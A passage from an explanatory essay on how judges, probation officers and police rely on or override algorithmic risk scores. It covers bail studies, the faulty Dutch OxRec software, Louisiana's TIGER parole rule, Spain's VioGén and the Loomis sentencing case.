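Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are probably right about how much the scores influence the judges whom researchers have studied. The Utah results, which their review doesn't cover, support the same conclusion. The evidence is less clear in the largest set of studies they cite, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues. It combined 22 studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where officials used risk assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but in a court that would otherwise lock up 50 of every 100 people, it would mean locking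 up about 39. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Places that adopt a tool often reform their bail rules at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effects of the two changes.

Modest influence doesn't rule out automation bias, however, because such bias depends on which decisions moved as well as how many. In Dane County, about six decisions in every hundred moved towards the PSA. In those cases the judge may have been reminded of something in the record or may have accepted a score that the file contradicted, and the agreement rate would be the same either way.

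Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also didn't search systematically, and they point out that the good studies cover only a few tools in a small number of mostly American settings. American trial judges are an unusual group to generalise from because they have a lot of discretion, usually hear from a lawyer on each side, and mostly have no supervisor who asks why they departed from a score. A police officer or prison psychologist may have none of these advantages. Spanish police and prison staff agree with their tools far more often than the Dane County judge did, although a high agreement rate doesn't by itself show that they follow the tools.

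## Can people tell when a score should be overruled?

A judge who accepts every score repeats all of the tool's mistakes, but she gains nothing from the scores if she ignores them. To do better than the tool, she has to follow the scores that are right and overrule the ones that are wrong. Justified trust needs this selective reliance, because she can't tell which scores are wrong from evidence that the tool works in general.

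A judge can have a reason for every override and still make more mistakes than if she had followed the tool. Suppose a tool recommends release or detention in 1,000 cases and is right in 700. The judge overrides 100 recommendations, each time for a reason she could explain, such as a new job or an evasive answer. If the tool was right in 60 of those 100 cases, her overrides introduce 60 errors and correct 40, so the number of correct decisions falls from 700 to 680.

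The tool is wrong in 30% of all cases and in 40% of the ones she overrides, so she finds its mistakes more often than she would by picking cases at random. But overrides improve accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than half of them.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described an ideal case for overriding a formula. The formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, and should ignore the prediction. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost decisive. Most of what a judge learns at a bail hearing is harder to verify or less conclusive. For example, a judge may hear that the 22-year-old with a score of 5 for new arrest has just started a steady job. In New Mexico, a 5 meant a risk of 34% and a 3 meant 20%. The job would lower his risk to 20% only if steady jobs were about twice as common among people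 with a 5 who are not arrested again as among those who are. They may be, but hardly any judges have seen the figures.

Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 100 overrides were all releases against a recommendation to detain, 40 people avoided a pointless stay in jail and 60 went on to miss court or commit an offence. Anyone who thinks a pointless detention is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed court date or an offence would approve of the overrides. A fair test therefore has to separate a judge's skill from her leniency.

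### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this question using 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own pretrial tool, which gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6 and recommends detention only for those who score 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

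Some of those overrides show only that a judge prefers to release more people, or fewer, than the tool's designers did. Angelova and her colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare her 80 with the 80 who have the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but uses a different cutoff will have released the same 80 people. If more of her 80 than of the tool's 80 miss court or are arrested again, her ranking is worse than the tool's.

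Selective labels are a problem here too, because the judge will have jailed some of the 80 lowest-scoring people. The researchers use other judges' results to estimate how those people would have behaved. As in the New York study, cases reached the judges more or less by chance, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Suppose that when judges release 80% of the low-scoring group, 12% of those released fail, and when judges release 90%, 13% fail. A line through those two points reaches 14% at full release, the estimate for the whole group.

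By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% and 10% figures in the abstract on the *Review of Economic Studies* website.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Of the people released, 15.9% failed, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, those figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have failed, which means they tended to jail the safer defendants. This result is the most likely to be quoted, but it is the weakest in the paper. The 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the rate for jailed people could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. The 69%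 is similarly uncertain, with a range from roughly 40% to nearly all judges. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. Results were similar with several other estimation methods and when the researchers counted only violent arrests.

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes in forecasting may have been mistakes about what defendants could afford. The researchers count a defendant as detained if he couldn't pay his bail, even if the judge set an amount she thought he could afford. The judges also had little chance to learn information the tool didn't use. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. Judges might have better reasons to override the tool in a court that holds proper hearings.

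In Dane County, the judge did at least as well as the PSA's recommendations, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence above. The researchers there tested the recommendations as issued, and the county's grid called for cash bail more often than the judge did. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still produce worse recommendations if local officials set the threshold badly.

### What the better judges looked at

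The researchers couldn't confidently estimate any individual judge's skill, even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, but they could divide the judges into two groups. They counted a judge as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, so that group includes some judges who probably did worse. On average, the high-skill group's defendants failed 1.5 points less often than they would have under the algorithm, and the other group's failed 3.5 points more often. A judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences weren't just luck.

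The better judges overrode scores about as often as the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. No other characteristic made a detectable difference, including experience, politics and a law degree.

Both groups treated the facts in the formula almost identically. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than other defendants with the same score. They differed in how they used what the formula leaves out, which economists call private information. To show this, Angelova and her colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts in the formula. The weaker judges did worse than their model, while the better judges did better than theirs, so whatever else the better judges were considering must have helped.

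Weaker judges were more reluctant than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted failure well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning sign noted by a pretrial officer, such as a threat to a witness, although these facts did predict failure. When 28 of the judges answered a survey about setting bail, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. With so few judges, those differences could just about be due to chance.

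Better judges also set different conditions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They relied less on money bail, and were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment. If the treatment worked, some of their success came from changing what defendants did rather than from predicting it.

The clearest example of a bad reason to override the algorithm is judges' reaction to crimes committed by other defendants. Occasionally, a judge handled a case in which someone on pretrial release, usually released by a different judge, had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Over the judge's next four shifts, the release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, and the extra detentions were mostly of people the algorithm had recommended releasing. The rate returned to normal by the fourth shift.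 It fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and barely changed for white defendants. The drop came entirely from the weaker group of judges, with no detectable reaction among the better ones.

Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges more selective either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. The judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before an election, then soon returned to their usual behavior. Following these recommendations more often hardly changed the rate of pretrial misconduct.

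### When the computer gets the sum wrong

The scores in the bail study were presumably what the formula should have produced. People may find it easier to spot a score based on incorrect data, and a software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to test this.

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. For a time, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some families received the wrong score. The county disclosed the fault publicly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

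The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls that deserved the highest scores. They also departed from the tool in many of the cases where they should have. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

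The screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The highest scores came with a label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a family with that label. When the label was a mistake, they still investigated 57% of the families, not far below the 66% for all labeled families.

These results don't show that anyone noticed a fault. A screener who read the family's file and judged it for herself would tend to agree with the correct score, because it came from the same facts. The screeners seem to have protected the families by continuing to read the files. De-Arteaga and her colleagues point out that staff could still open the original records, where the information was correct, and that they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The tool also didn't explain its scores. An explanation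 might have exposed the zeros, or persuaded the screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

Courts meet some of these conditions. A judge who receives the criminal history with the score can see that someone has counted a conviction twice. But if the mistake is in the database, the history will contain it too. The defendant may be the only person who could point it out, and the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided before they heard from him.

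Sentencing in Maryland provides some direct evidence, because officials there sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of this research, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. For violent offences, they were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low. So judges caught some errors, but they were more likely to correct a recommendation that was too high than one that was too low.

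In the Allegheny study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool should have shown, and the correct score could be found in the records. A bail judge faces another kind of error when the tool has every fact right but the defendant behaves differently from most people with his score. No record available at the hearing shows whether he will. The two studies are therefore compatible. People who keep looking at the evidence can often correct a miscalculated score, but there is much less reason to think they can tell when a correctly calculated score will turn out wrong.

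### What volunteers can show about judges

In an experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and gave each of them 25 short profiles of real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested. Half of them also saw a risk score from a model with an AUC of 0.67, about the same as that of the tools courts use. On top of their fee, participants earned a bonus of up to $2, which was larger the closer their estimates were to what had happened.

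People who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score alone. Those who were more confident in their own performance tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. The average bonus across the experiment was $1.54. In the data from which Green and Chen drew the profiles, 29.8% of defendants had failed. If the profiles were typical of that data, a participant who answered "30%" every time without reading them would have earned about $1.58.

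The score also influenced people differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measure influence by how far the score moved people's estimates. For example, if people estimate a risk of 40% without the score and 50% after seeing a score of 60%, they have moved halfway to the score. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it moved them 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score when the defendant was Black.

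The experiment can tell us only so much about judges, because the participants lacked information that judges have. Their profiles contained only the five facts in the model, plus race and sex. This gave them almost no legitimate reason to override the score, so most departures from it were bound to make things worse. The better bail judges beat the algorithm by using information it didn't have, which participants in this kind of experiment can't do.

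Volunteers may not try very hard, either. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked 531 lay people to predict whether offenders from Pennsylvania would be arrested again. Most of the assessments took less than ten seconds, and participants often predicted a new arrest even though they had put the chance of one well below 50%. We can't assume that judges reason this way, although a judge who decides from a printout before a five-minute hearing is in a somewhat similar position.

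Experiments with volunteers can show which habits to look for in court, but they are a poor guide to how often a judge's overrides are right. One habit that volunteers and judges share is giving the same score different weight for different defendants, as the sentencing experiment with rich and poor defendants showed.

Manuel Portela and colleagues (2024) included professionals in their experiment, which used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, Catalonia's instrument for assessing prisoners. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) confirms that RisCanvi is still in routine use there. The experiment compared people recruited online with students and practitioners in relevant fields, some of whom used RisCanvi at work. The tool improved both groups' predictions, and the second group did better overall. In discussions afterwards, professionals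 rejected a fully automatic system but thought the tool useful for checking their own view of a difficult case. These results are more encouraging than those from Green and Chen's volunteers, though the professionals' judgments also had no real consequences.

### Does anything help?

The most popular proposal is to explain the score. Later in 2019, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a score in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. These included explaining which facts had raised or lowered it, asking participants for their own prediction first, and telling them the outcome after each case. Almost every version made predictions more accurate than having no score, but none led people to rely on the score more when it was accurate than when it wasn't.

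That result is disappointing for explanations, but it makes sense. A judge who learns that a man's score is high because he is young and has a charge pending still doesn't know whether he is an exception. An explanation does help with mistaken facts. If a defence lawyer can see that the tool added three points for a pending charge, she can check whether the charge is really pending, which she couldn't do if she saw only a score of 5 out of 6.

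A second proposal is to state how uncertain the score is. People do respond to accuracy figures, but Green and Chen describe earlier experiments in which participants relied on algorithms that the researchers had described as inaccurate, and trusted random numbers presented as accurate. A single figure for the whole tool also can't help anyone choose which scores to override. The failure rate at each score is more useful, because it shows how much a new fact would have to change the estimated risk to alter the decision. A judge who would detain only above a 50% risk needs no special reason to release someone from a group in which 40% fail, even if the tool labels that group high risk.

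Some reformers want judges to write down their own view before they see the score, so that the score doesn't influence it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by showing some participants the score at once and having others answer first, then revise if they wished after seeing it. The order made no appreciable difference, and the people who saw the score first were not anchored to it. Judges might behave differently, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that writing down a view first would improve their decisions by itself.

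A more radical version never shows the judge the score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a scheme in which a person and an algorithm each make a prediction. If they agree, the prediction stands, and if they don't, a second person decides. The paper argues that combining independent judgments works better than giving people advice, and its tests include 1,983 of Fogliato and colleagues' cases.

The gain from combining human judgment with a score depends on whether people and algorithms make different mistakes. In Dressel and Farid's experiment, the average participant was right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of two such participants and COMPAS would be right 69% of the time. But the experiment suggests that mistakes overlap heavily. A majority vote of 20 participants would have been right about 86% of the time if each had erred independently,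 yet the actual figure was 67%. The participants all read the same few facts about each defendant, and most of them misjudged the same unusual defendants.

*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) used those participants' answers to build models that combined human predictions with COMPAS scores. People and COMPAS disagreed in systematic ways, but the combined models were not significantly better at predicting who would reoffend. A second opinion is most useful when it draws on information the algorithm lacks, such as what people can learn in a courtroom but not from a short written profile.

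The remaining option is feedback, which bail judges already get when the news reports an occasional terrible crime. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted to such news by jailing people who had nothing to do with the crime. Systematic feedback ought to be better. Angelova and her colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the people they released who went on to fail, including facts that the algorithm doesn't use. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Feedback helped the volunteers in Dressel and Farid's experiment match COMPAS's accuracy. But in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants seldom changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice, and neither learning the outcomes nor being paid for accuracy made them more likely to follow it. Paying them to follow the advice did, but that doesn't show they could tell when to follow it.

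Feedback to individual judges would also be slow. A judge who handles 610 cases in three and a half years and overrides the tool in 18% of them makes about 110 overrides, too few to show reliably whether she is good at it. A county that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool therefore couldn't identify them with confidence.

A county could learn more if its judges recorded why they departed from a recommendation. It could pool several hundred releases that cited a steady job and compare their failure rate with that of other released people who had the same scores. After a few years, its judges would know whether a steady job is a good reason to overrule a score. The method works only for lenient overrides, since nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers also recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, and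 nearly all of those were for detention.

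## What has happened where scores were relied on unchecked?

For more than seven years, Dutch probation officers received risk scores from faulty software called OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism). They could depart from a score if they gave a reason. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security, a government watchdog, described the faults in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026).

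The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service introduced OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, in 2018. Staff must use it in the reports they write for prosecutors and judges on suspects, convicted people and prisoners, and they applied it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. An officer answers 13 questions about matters such as age, past violence, work, income and drug use. OxRec estimates the chance of any new offence, and of a new violent offence, within one and two years. It also sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Medium risk starts at 30% and high risk at 50% for any new offence, compared with 10% and 30% for a violent one.

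### Seven years of swapped formulas

Researchers at Oxford built OxRec from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. Their leader was the psychiatrist Seena Fazel, who also led the review of sentencing tools described earlier. The Dutch version has one formula for people who have been in prison and another for people who haven't, since the first group reoffends more. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of former prisoners are back in contact with the justice system within two years. After community service or supervision, the figure is about 34%. (Prisoners more often have a record already, which explains part of the gap.)

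The service's software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. It therefore overstated the risk of a suspect who had never been in prison and understated the risk of a man leaving prison after two years. People who had spent less than six months in prison got the correct formula because of a second mistake. The software counted them as non-prisoners, and the swap then gave them the prisoners' formula.

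The weight for drug misuse was also wrong, at 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the formula for any new offence. In a model like OxRec, this error would have only a small effect, lowering a drug user's predicted risk from 40% to about 38%.

The remaining problems came from questions that the service left out. Officers couldn't record a severe mental illness such as psychosis, because the Dutch data used to test OxRec didn't include it. The software scored everyone as if they had no such illness, which understated the risk of people who did. The service also dropped the original question about migration background, whose use would have been direct discrimination. OxRec gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. That works on average for a whole population but gives the wrong figure for each individual. The Inspectorate says that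 the service should have had all the weights recalculated without the missing questions.

Even the formula as published worked less well in the Netherlands. The Inspectorate gives an AUC of 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which is ordinary for such tools. The Dutch figure comes from the developers' own 2019 study, which followed 15,401 people. They found that OxRec greatly overstated Dutch reoffending, so they scaled everyone's risk down. One possible reason for the lower AUC is that 11 of the 13 questions had changed meaning. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

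The developers ran this study before the service began using OxRec, and they tested the published formula. The 0.68 is therefore the AUC of a version that Dutch officers never had. The Inspectorate gives no AUC for the version they used.

### What does the 21% measure?

To estimate how much the faults mattered, the Inspectorate simulated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each one once following the developers' design and once following the service's software.

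| Category from the service's software | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the developers intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The category for any new offence was wrong in about 21% of combinations, and the category for violence in about 6%. According to Appendix B of the report, these are percentages of possible combinations of answers. The percentage of people given a wrong category could be quite different, because some combinations are common and others very rare.

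Suppose a tool has only two yes-or-no questions, giving four combinations of answers, and its software gets one combination wrong. A simulation like the Inspectorate's would give an error rate of 25%. But the software would be wrong about 70% of people if 70 of every 100 real clients gave those answers, and about 2% if only two did. OxRec's combinations are also unrepresentative of its clients. Half of them describe women, who made up about 9% of the people in the developers' Dutch study, and half describe someone with a severe mental illness. The simulation therefore doesn't support multiplying 43,500 by 21% to conclude that OxRec misjudged about 9,000 people a year.

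The method may also have affected the report's most alarming finding, that OxRec usually understated the risk, doing so in 75% of combinations for any new offence. The question about time in prison has four possible answers, and three of them are for six months or more. The swap lowered the risk for people who give those three answers, and they should make up three quarters of the combinations. But most Dutch prison sentences are shorter than six months, and the service also reports on many people who haven't been to prison. OxRec may therefore have overstated real people's risk more often than it understated it. However, the drug weight and the missing question about illness would have made it understate risk, and the Inspectorate gives no breakdown that would show which error was more common.

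What counts as an error is also debatable. The simulation compares the service's version with one that asks about migration background, so part of the 21% comes from a question the service had good reason to drop. But it leaves out the changed definitions of work and other facts, which may have caused more errors.

The figure became less accurate as it was repeated. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), says that the service wrongly assessed the risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The true figure is closer to a fifth, and the simulation contained no recommendations. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which sounds like a claim about failed predictions, but the simulation never compared OxRec's predictions with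 what people went on to do.

The service could probably find out how many people had the wrong category by running the correct formula on officers' answers. Those answers seem to be on file, since the Inspectorate says the service could have used the data collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec. The recalculation would replace the 21% with a count of people. De-Arteaga and colleagues did much the same for the faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County.

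### How much did officers rely on it?

In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgement matched OxRec's in 78% of cases (a figure unrelated to the 78.8% in the table). As in Dane County, that rate alone doesn't show how many judgements the tool changed. A 2021 study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which the Inspectorate also cites, is more informative. It found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history influenced the final judgement most. For violence, OxRec had the most influence, though the researchers didn't consider it decisive for judgements overall.

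The training encouraged this reliance on scores. A podcast for probation staff advised them to use both OxRec and their own judgement, then told them that their judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. That comparison was unfair to the officers, because even the untrained volunteers in Dressel and Farid's experiment did better than chance, and probation officers also interview the person and often people around them.

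The software also made it easy to agree with the score. It showed officers the score just before asking for their final judgement, and automatically copied the percentage and category into the report. Officers who disagreed had to explain why. The Inspectorate fears that seeing the score first could anchor officers' judgement, although Fogliato and colleagues found no such effect among volunteers.

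The Inspectorate interviewed five officers about how this worked in practice. They gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, and said it left them with less to think through and justify. It was sometimes decisive in doubtful cases. Some also said they still had to give full reasons and could certainly depart from the score. Five people can't represent the whole service, but their having less to think through is hard to reconcile with the service's description of OxRec as a "mirror" for professional judgement.

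The most useful test would be to compare how often officers agreed with the software when its category was right and when it was wrong. If they had departed from the wrong categories much more often than from the right ones, their judgement would have protected some of the people affected. The Inspectorate did not make this comparison, nor did it examine how far the scores changed officers' advice or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. It found 97 published judgments that refer to OxRec, but a reference doesn't show that the score affected the sentence.

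### Why nobody noticed

No officer could reasonably have caught the swap from one case. The error in the predicted risk of any new offence averaged five or six percentage points, and an officer can't tell from an interview whether a man's risk is 41% or 36%. Officers also couldn't see the weights, and they often didn't learn whether a client had reoffended.

The people who maintained the software were better placed to notice the swap, because the developers had published the whole formula and working out a few cases by hand would have exposed it. But the Inspectorate found that there were too few software tests, no regular validation, and no single person or body in charge of the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations.

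OxRec was worse than anyone at the service believed, yet officials relied on it no less from 2018 until the Inspectorate examined the code in 2025. The service's trust was therefore blind by the working test of whether officials would rely differently on a bad tool. The service did begin with better evidence than many American counties have, because it had commissioned a study on Dutch data before it started. In Durán and Formanek's terms, that study validated the formula, but nobody verified that the software calculated it correctly. Officers who believed that OxRec had been tested were right, but the software they used did a different calculation from the one tested.

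The service also did little about a warning it received in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. Two members of staff and Fazel replied in the same law journal that the Dutch version had no question about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The Inspectorate argues that if the score has so little effect, it probably adds little accuracy, and the service would lose almost nothing by removing it. The service had not compared OxRec with and without the neighbourhood score, or with and without income, which raises the same concern.

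### How the service and the ministry responded

The Inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have completed roughly 25,000 more assessments in those seven months, some with the formulas still swapped. According to the state secretary's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the service could not responsibly have stopped earlier, because stopping affected many employees, who first needed new working arrangements.

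That explanation shows how dependent on the tool the service had become. If OxRec had been only a final check on judgements officers had already formed, they should have been able to work without it fairly quickly. The replacement arrangements were also quite simple. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing note for the state secretary, says that officers continue to assess risk with the service's structured questionnaire and a colleague may check the result.

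The service accepted all of the recommendations. Jessica Westerik, a director, called the conclusions confronting and valuable on behalf of the three organisations, according to ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. In a television interview reported by DutchNews.nl, she said she couldn't rule out that courts had released people too early or given them longer sentences because of OxRec, but thought it very unlikely.

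That estimate seems hard to support. In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary at the time told Parliament that he regretted the errors, but that nobody could establish afterwards whether they had changed any advice because, he argued, an officer's judgement can't be reconstructed. In March, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), his successor told another member of parliament that there were no known cases of people receiving harsher punishments because of an algorithm. But if nobody can trace such cases, the lack of known ones doesn't show that there were none.

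The ministry is right that the officers' reasoning is lost, but it could still narrow down which cases the wrong scores may have affected. It could recalculate the stored scores to find the people who had been put in the wrong category. A reviewer could then set aside the cases in which the officer had overruled the score, and read the reports in the rest. Some of those people may still be in prison or under supervision, and they have an interest in knowing whether the error affected them.

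The developers' published work doesn't answer the Inspectorate's main criticism. The state secretary cited their 2022 article on OxRec in the Netherlands as a source for research linking the tool's questions to reoffending. That research may justify asking about income on grounds of accuracy, but it can't show that the Dutch software used the answers correctly. The article also appeared four years before the Inspectorate's report.

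OxRec does not appear to be back in use as of early October 2026. The ministry intends to bring it back once the service has made all the improvements, and promised Parliament a report in autumn 2026. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register that dates from just after the pause, lists the tool as "in development" and says that the service is repeating the Dutch validation. The entry also says that there is always meaningful human intervention when staff use OxRec, but it doesn't mention the faults.

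A new validation would help only if the researchers tested the scores that the service's own software produces. If they tested the published formula again, they could get a good AUC and still miss another programming mistake.

### A score that officials cannot weigh

Dutch officers could overrule OxRec, even if they seldom knew when to. Louisiana's parole board doesn't have that choice. Under a law passed in 2024, most people already in the state's prisons can have a parole hearing only if a tool called TIGER rates them low risk. (For nearly all crimes committed after 1 August 2024, the state abolished parole altogether.)

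ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News reported in April 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old who was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He was nearly blind and used a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. The corrections department said that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some would have been ineligible for parole anyway.

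Alexander's case is close to Meehl's example of the man with the broken leg. Alexander's disabilities may be slightly less decisive, because a man in a wheelchair can still sell drugs. But they are easy to verify, and any sensible board would want to consider them. TIGER uses facts such as criminal history and age at first arrest, and does not count what prisoners have done to reform.

The board has to turn Alexander away whatever its members think of TIGER, so its complete agreement with the score is no evidence of what they believe. The trust that matters is that of the legislators who wrote the rule, and they had weak grounds for it. One of TIGER's creators told the reporters that it was meant to help prisons decide what classes or counselling a person needed. If TIGER wrongly rates a low-risk man as needing counselling, he spends some afternoons on a course, but under the new law the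 same mistake can keep him in prison for years longer.

On the working test, Louisiana does worse than the Netherlands. If TIGER's ratings became random, the board would have to keep following them until the corrections department replaced the tool or the legislature changed the law. The law also makes errors in the ratings harder to discover. When people with moderate ratings could still get parole, analysts could check how many of those released reoffended. Now these people stay in prison until their sentences allow release without the board, by which time they are older and may behave differently. Analysts could still use records from before the law to check how well the ratings worked, but those records will become outdated.

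### Police who can raise the score but not lower it

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports abuse, an officer answers a list of questions about the incident, the man and her situation. The system produces a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide.

Officers reportedly leave VioGén's level unchanged in about 95% of cases. The rules allowed them to raise the level but not to lower it, so the figure means that they raised it in about one case in twenty. A *New York Times* investigation in 2024 cited the 95% as a sign of near-total deference, but it would include any cases in which an officer thought the level too high and had to accept it. The figure also isn't comparable with the 78% for OxRec, because Dutch officers could depart from the score in either direction.

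The source of the figure is another reason for caution. It became widely known through a 2022 audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms. Eticas used public documents and interviews, including with 31 women who had been through the process, but it didn't have the Interior Ministry's case data, so it couldn't have measured the rate itself. The figure also predates the version police now use. Spain introduced VioGén 2 in 2025 and abolished the lowest level, "no appreciable risk", so officers' behaviour may have changed too.

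The newspaper's investigation opened with the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022, weeks after VioGén had rated her risk as low. It also cited a judicial review of 98 killings, in which 55 of the women had a low or negligible rating. Most women in the system had such ratings, so most of the victims could have had them even if VioGén distinguished between women at higher and lower risk. If four in five women had low or negligible ratings, which is probably a little below the true share, those with higher ratings were about three times as likely to be killed as the rest. Women with higher ratings also received more protection, so the difference in danger may have been larger.

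VioGén's result on the working test is mixed. The ministry has revised the questions several times and in 2019 added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. Its researchers have published comparisons of the ratings with later reports of violence. The ministry was therefore checking its tool and acting on the results, which the Dutch service could not claim to have done. But the ministry also runs the system, and Eticas could not repeat the ministry's tests.

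Trust in a particular rating is harder to defend. The rating depends on what a frightened woman tells an officer shortly after an attack, and the officer may be the only person who notices that she is leaving something out. Officers should be willing to raise a rating even when the change is probably unnecessary, because failing to raise one can lead to a woman's death, which is far worse than wasting police time. Whether raising the rating in one case in twenty is enough depends on how many women left at a low level suffered further violence, and on whether officers had any sign of the danger at the time.

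## Must a judge or defendant be able to see how a score was made?

Although the developers of OxRec published its formula, the Dutch probation service used faulty software for more than seven years. The company that sells COMPAS keeps its weights secret, so a defendant can't check the calculation. Eric Loomis, a defendant in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, brought the best-known legal challenge to that secrecy and lost.

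### Loomis and the secret weights

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The plea agreement "read in" the other three, so they couldn't lead to convictions but the judge could still count them against him at sentencing.

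The judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment rated Loomis high risk for pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, the three risks it covered. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether a person goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them as a factor in the sentence anyway. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He was sentenced to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half.

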